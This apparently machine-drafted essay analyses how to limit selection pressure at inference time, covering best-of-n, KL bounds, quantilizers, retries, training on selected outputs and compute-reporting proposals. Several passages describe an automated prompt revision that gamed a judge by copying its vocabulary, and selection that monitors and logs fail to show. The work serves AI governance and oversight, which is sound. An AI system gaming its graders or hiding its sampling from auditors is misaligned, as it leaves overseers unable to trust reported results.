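This count overstates the selection in a vote and understates it in a tree search that chooses among eight options ten times. Multiplying together the number of options in each choice behind an output fixes this. For the tree search, that gives 8¹⁰, or about 1.1 billion. If a developer caps the product at 64, the system can make one choice among 64 candidates, two choices among eight, or six choices between two. The highest possible selection pressure is then 3.2, 2.4 or 1.2 nats, respectively.

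To apply such a limit, the developer has to know which outputs compete, and the number of active agents doesn't show that.

### Estimated KL divergence

KL divergence ranks the five systems correctly. It also adds up over steps, so a single limit in nats could cover both best-of-n and tree search. But it is hard to measure in practice. Beirami and colleagues' proposed estimate requires the probability of the delivered text under the original model, which outsiders often can't compute. Anyone who knows the number of candidates and steps can use the upper bounds on the divergence instead, but then the KL limit is a sample limit on a logarithmic scale.

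A KL limit also protects less against rare outputs than a sample limit does. Because KL divergence is an average, a modest limit can allow a huge increase in the probability of one rare output. Best-of-64 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million output to at most 64 in a million, and its KL divergence is at most 3.17 nats. Another method could stay within the same 3.17 nats and produce that output 27% of the time, if it kept the relative frequencies of the other outputs unchanged.

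Wahi adds that distance from the original model doesn't determine how badly a scorer's errors will affect a system. Selection can move the outputs a long way in a direction where the scorer is accurate, or a short way towards a flaw that the model already produces fairly often. Two systems with the same KL divergence may therefore need very different amounts of checking.

### Choosing at random from the top

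A developer can also keep the number of candidates the same and select among them less aggressively. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a rule in *Quantilizers*, a paper for a 2016 workshop. The abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), describes an agent that is meant to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action may do enormous damage that nobody thought to include in the score.

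A *quantilizer* instead ranks the possible actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to how likely each originally was. With q = 1%, it picks from the best 1% of what the system would ordinarily do.

The rule limits harm even when nobody can say in advance what the harm will be. The top fraction q makes up a share q of all single tries. Drawing only from that fraction makes each action in it 1/q times as likely as before and makes all others impossible. For any cost that is never negative,

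expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of a single try

If a single try causes one dollar of damage on average, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes at most 100 dollars on average. A quantilizer reaches its maximum only if all the damage comes from actions in the top fraction.

Best-of-n has the same kind of guarantee, with n in place of 1/q, so a quantilizer with q = 1/64 has the same worst-case multiplier as best-of-64. The quantilizer departs further from the base distribution on average, with a KL divergence of log 64, or 4.2 nats, compared with 3.2 for best-of-64. It also achieves the highest average rank possible under that multiplier, because it gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows and none to the rest.

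The practical advantage is that the multiplier no longer depends on how many candidates the system draws. Software can approximate a quantilizer by drawing N candidates and picking one of the k best at random. Each candidate then has at most a 1/k chance of being delivered, so no output becomes more than N/k times as likely.

| Rule | Candidates drawn | Largest increase in an output's probability | KL at most, in nats | Average rank of the delivered output |
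|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 16 | 16 times | 1.8 | 0.941 |
| Random pick from the top 4 of 64 | 64 | 16 times | 2.3 | 0.962 |
| Ideal quantilizer, q = 1/16 | No fixed number | 16 times | 2.8 | 0.969 |
| Best of 64 | 64 | 64 times | 3.2 | 0.985 |

Picking from the top four of 64 candidates uses four times the computation of best-of-16, but it gives higher-scoring answers with the same limit on rare harm. Under a cap on candidates, it would count the same as best-of-64, although its multiplier is only a quarter as large.

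In the earlier example, one answer in 1,000 is flawed and the scorer badly overrates it. With a million candidates, best-of-n delivers almost only flawed answers. A quantilizer with q = 1% delivers a flawed answer 10% of the time, no matter how many candidates the system draws. Its answers have an average true quality of 2.4, slightly above the 2.3 that best-of-n reaches with the best choice of n. Unlike soft best-of-n, a quantilizer uses only the ranking, so the size of the scorer's error doesn't matter.

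The developer still has to set q well above the share of answers that the scorer badly overrates, and that share is hard to measure when it is small. With q = 0.1% in this example, the top fraction contains only flawed answers, so the quantilizer always returns a flawed one.

The guarantee also covers only a single try, and it limits risk only relative to the model's ordinary behavior. If that behavior is already dangerous, limiting the increase to a factor of 16 offers little protection. An agent that applies the rule to each of ten steps can make a harmful sequence up to (1/q)¹⁰ times as likely, as can a tree search. The rule also can't undo what discarded branches have already done.

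### How the limits treat the five systems

Suppose a developer makes each limit just strict enough to rule out best-of-64. The table shows how each limit would affect the other systems, using the upper bounds on KL divergence.

| Limit | One chain | Vote over 64 | Tree search | Four agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 512,000 total tokens | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Under 64 chains for any one choice | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
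| Under 3.17 nats of KL divergence | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| No output 64 times as likely | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |

The first two limits need only simple counts, but they block the vote and allow the strongest selection. The other two rank the methods correctly, but the developer has to know how the system chooses. The table omits a per-chain budget because no setting would rule out best-of-64, which could always use shorter chains.

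### Selection across several requests

All these limits apply to one output or one request, but people often make several requests before they use an answer. If someone runs a best-of-64 system 16 times and keeps the answer they like most, they have chosen from 1,024 candidates, even though each request looks the same as before. This can make an output at most 1,024 times as likely as it would be in a single sample, which is 16 times the limit the developer intended.

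A company may generate 500 slogans, each with a single reasoning chain, and print only one. If a million people ask a chatbot the same question and the strangest answer spreads on social media, most readers will see a one-in-a-million output, even though the model wrote it in one try. The people who share answers act as the scorer, and the AI company's logs don't include their choice.

Automated retries are easier to see if the software keeps a record of them. In one of the two conditions McFadyen and colleagues tested, the model received feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct and could submit up to 999 times. The run stopped at the first fully correct answer. Repeated submission improved performance on all five benchmarks in the main experiment. A user without the answer key must rely on a weaker check and would probably gain less.

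Providers restrict how many requests a customer can make per minute, but these rate limits do little to limit selection. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation in May 2026 allowed 50 requests per minute at its lowest paid tier and 4,000 at a higher one. If no other limit applies first, that is 3,000 or 240,000 candidates in an hour. Picking the best of them gives at most 7.0 or 11.4 nats, so an 80-fold difference in the rate limit changes the maximum by only 4.4 nats. A user can also spread requests over several accounts, so to limit retries, the provider would have to recognize when requests come from the same person and concern the same task.

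### Orchestration that the logs only partly show

When a provider's own software starts the chains, a customer depends on what the provider reports. OpenAI's *Observability and usage*, a documentation page for its agents service, explains how developers can look up the tokens used by the root agent and each subagent. It describes these counts as "best-effort", and they may change later or be missing. The page warns that missing usage does not mean zero usage, so software that treats a missing count as zero would understate the total.

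Even complete counts would not show whether the subagents competed or divided the work. To show that, the log would have to record each subagent's assignment and which results the root agent used.

### Training a model on its own winners

Selection can also happen before deployment. A developer draws many candidates for each prompt in a large set, keeps the highest-scoring candidates, and trains the model to write answers like those. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta used best-of-n outputs in this way to train Llama 2, and list several newer methods that train a model to reproduce the whole best-of-n distribution.

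As with *BOND*, the usual measurements then no longer show the selection. After perfect training for n = 64, a monitor at deployment would record one chain of 8,000 tokens, one candidate and a KL divergence of zero.

The developer can then repeat the process with the new model. The best of 64 winners, each of which was the best of 64, is the best of 4,096 original candidates. After three rounds, one chain corresponds to the best of 262,144, with a KL divergence of up to 11.5 nats from the first model. These figures are for an ideal case, since real training imitates the winners imperfectly and changes other things too. They also assume the same scorer in every round, so any flaw that the scorer rates highly becomes more common each time.

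The Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how far repeated search and training can improve a system when success can be measured reliably. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes how DeepMind used tree search to improve the program's play, trained the network to predict the improved moves, and repeated this for 40 days. With search, the final program was rated 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the network was still rated 3,055. Measuring its computation per move would reveal almost none of the search that had produced this skill. Ord noted in October 2025 that no lab had visibly succeeded with the same process for language models, and that it might stop producing improvements early.

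The effects of selection can also persist in a prompt. Wahi reports that an automated process revised a system's instructions to raise its score. One revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, which increased the share of outputs that passed the judge's check of their reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Every later output used that prompt, so the gain needed no further sampling. Capping the prompt's length or the number of edits wouldn't bound this effect, since one added line can change a model's behavior a great deal.

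A KL limit would cover both kinds of change if the developer measured divergence from a fixed earlier model with its original prompt. But the figure would then also include every unrelated change since then, and would soon be hard to interpret. A record of how the developer produced the training data and the prompt may be more useful.

### Proposals to limit or report inference computation

Most policy interest in this subject comes from concern about laws and proposals that use training computation to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Ord argues that computation at deployment makes such thresholds less effective. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might use 10,000 times more computation per answer and perform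 like one trained with 10²⁷.

Ord would keep training thresholds but suggests two adjustments. Regulators could set a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to use a lot of computation when answering. They could also rely more on tests of what a model can do with a large inference budget. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to account for inference computation, but Ansari says existing thresholds do not address inference. Both can be true, because the threshold determines which models the stricter rules cover, while the code concerns what developers do once those rules apply.

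An earlier paper by Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), found that nobody had yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference. *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, lists twenty possible mechanisms, including counts of tokens per request, separate counts of reasoning tokens, and rate limits, but none that counts candidates or measures selection. Fifteen already have some technical basis in commercial products. Ansari cautions that this readiness assumes a cooperative provider, and rates none of the mechanisms as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

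In *The Inference Gap*, a poster at the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, Caparelli Piochi asks developers to declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can set per call. This is the declaration closest to a per-chain budget, and it would be the same for all five systems in the first table. Piochi points out that one agent task can involve hundreds of calls. With a declared budget of 8,000 tokens per call, a task of 300 calls could use 2.4 million tokens. Piochi also proposes testing for dangerous capabilities at the largest budget in deployment, and logging full reasoning traces for high-risk uses. Those tests would be more informative if the budget covered the whole task. Piochi notes that the declaration would not reflect what a model learned from a stronger one, and suggests disclosing where a model's training data came from.

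McFadyen and colleagues, like Brown, want curves of capability against computation, but they also ask evaluators to report how the system used the computation, including retries, feedback and parallel attempts. Their results support this second request, because parallel attempts helped most on self-contained questions and least on tasks where the agent works in a persistent environment. AISI's *More compute, more capability* says the institute is trying to define the smallest budget at which a test is informative, by checking whether more computation still lets a model solve harder tasks.

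Brown's lecture slides *RL for LLMs* (2026) contrast the budgets of typical safety evaluations, under $100, with the $10 million that a state could easily spend. If the state spent it all on independent $100 attempts, an attack with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. Other uses of the money, such as longer runs, might well do better.

Some proposals from the second half of 2026 would limit computation at the level of the company to slow AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. This would restrict research but not the computation spent on a single answer. If a company had more computing power set aside for customers than those customers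 needed, it could use the surplus to draw more candidates per answer.

Under Dean and Larsen's plan, companies would log the tokens, model and customer key for each piece of inference, and whether the output is later used in training. An independent auditor would check the totals, and the company might publish them every two weeks. The training field would be particularly useful in helping an auditor find cases where a model learns from selected outputs. The log would not record the number of candidates, but an auditor could find some candidates by looking for repeated prompts in the saved transcripts. This would not work for customers whose agreements forbid keeping transcripts.

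*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any restriction on AI research needs such audits, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors. A limit on candidates needs them too, because a provider could otherwise draw 1,000 samples on unmonitored machines and report the winner as a single chain.

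OpenAI has proposed common limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, taken here after the first stage of training. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls this useful but weaker than other options, and mentions that it doesn't account for advances outside that stage. Sampling is an example, since a model's perplexity is the same whether a system draws one answer or a million.

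None of these proposals would cap the number of candidates behind a single answer. They mainly aim to find out what models can do or to slow their development, and total computation is a reasonable measure for those purposes. A limit on selection would instead aim to keep delivered outputs close to those that developers have tested.

### The case for keeping per-chain budgets

A per-chain budget is simple to enforce because the software that runs the model can count tokens as they appear and stop at the limit, whatever the chain is for. Enforcing a limit on total tokens per output requires linking all the chains that contributed to an answer, perhaps across several requests. A limit on selection also requires identifying the candidates and the rule for choosing among them. Each extra piece of information gives a developer another chance to make a mistake or choose a convenient definition.

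A token budget for each chain also limits which tasks the model can do. If a task requires a long series of steps that each depend on the last, 64 chains of 8,000 tokens cannot replace one chain of 512,000, because best-of-64 can only return what the model can write in 8,000 tokens. Brown's slides describe best-of-n and voting as faster than a single long chain but less efficient with computation, so a developer who gets around the budget by drawing more samples will usually use more computation. The budget also caps how much a person or monitoring program has to read to check one chain, although 64 chains need 64 times as much checking.

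This argument is weaker for agents, because they can pass their work from one chain to the next. In the main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, each call had at most 16,000 reasoning tokens, but the next call could build on the task's history. When that history exceeded 130,000 tokens, software replaced older parts with a summary. A line of thought could therefore continue for millions of tokens without any call exceeding its limit. To limit its length, a developer would have to count tokens across all the calls in the path, including those the model wrote in summaries.

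A per-chain budget also works well with a limit on candidates. The n-fold guarantee multiplies a behavior's single-try rate, which depends on how long the model may reason. Suppose tests with 8,000-token chains show that a harmful answer occurs at most once in 100,000 tries. If the deployed system keeps the same chain limit and picks the best of at most 16 independent candidates, it delivers such an answer at most 16 times in 100,000 on similar prompts. If the developer raises the chain limit to 80,000 tokens, the measured rate may no longer hold, and the tests have to be rerun before the multiplier is used.
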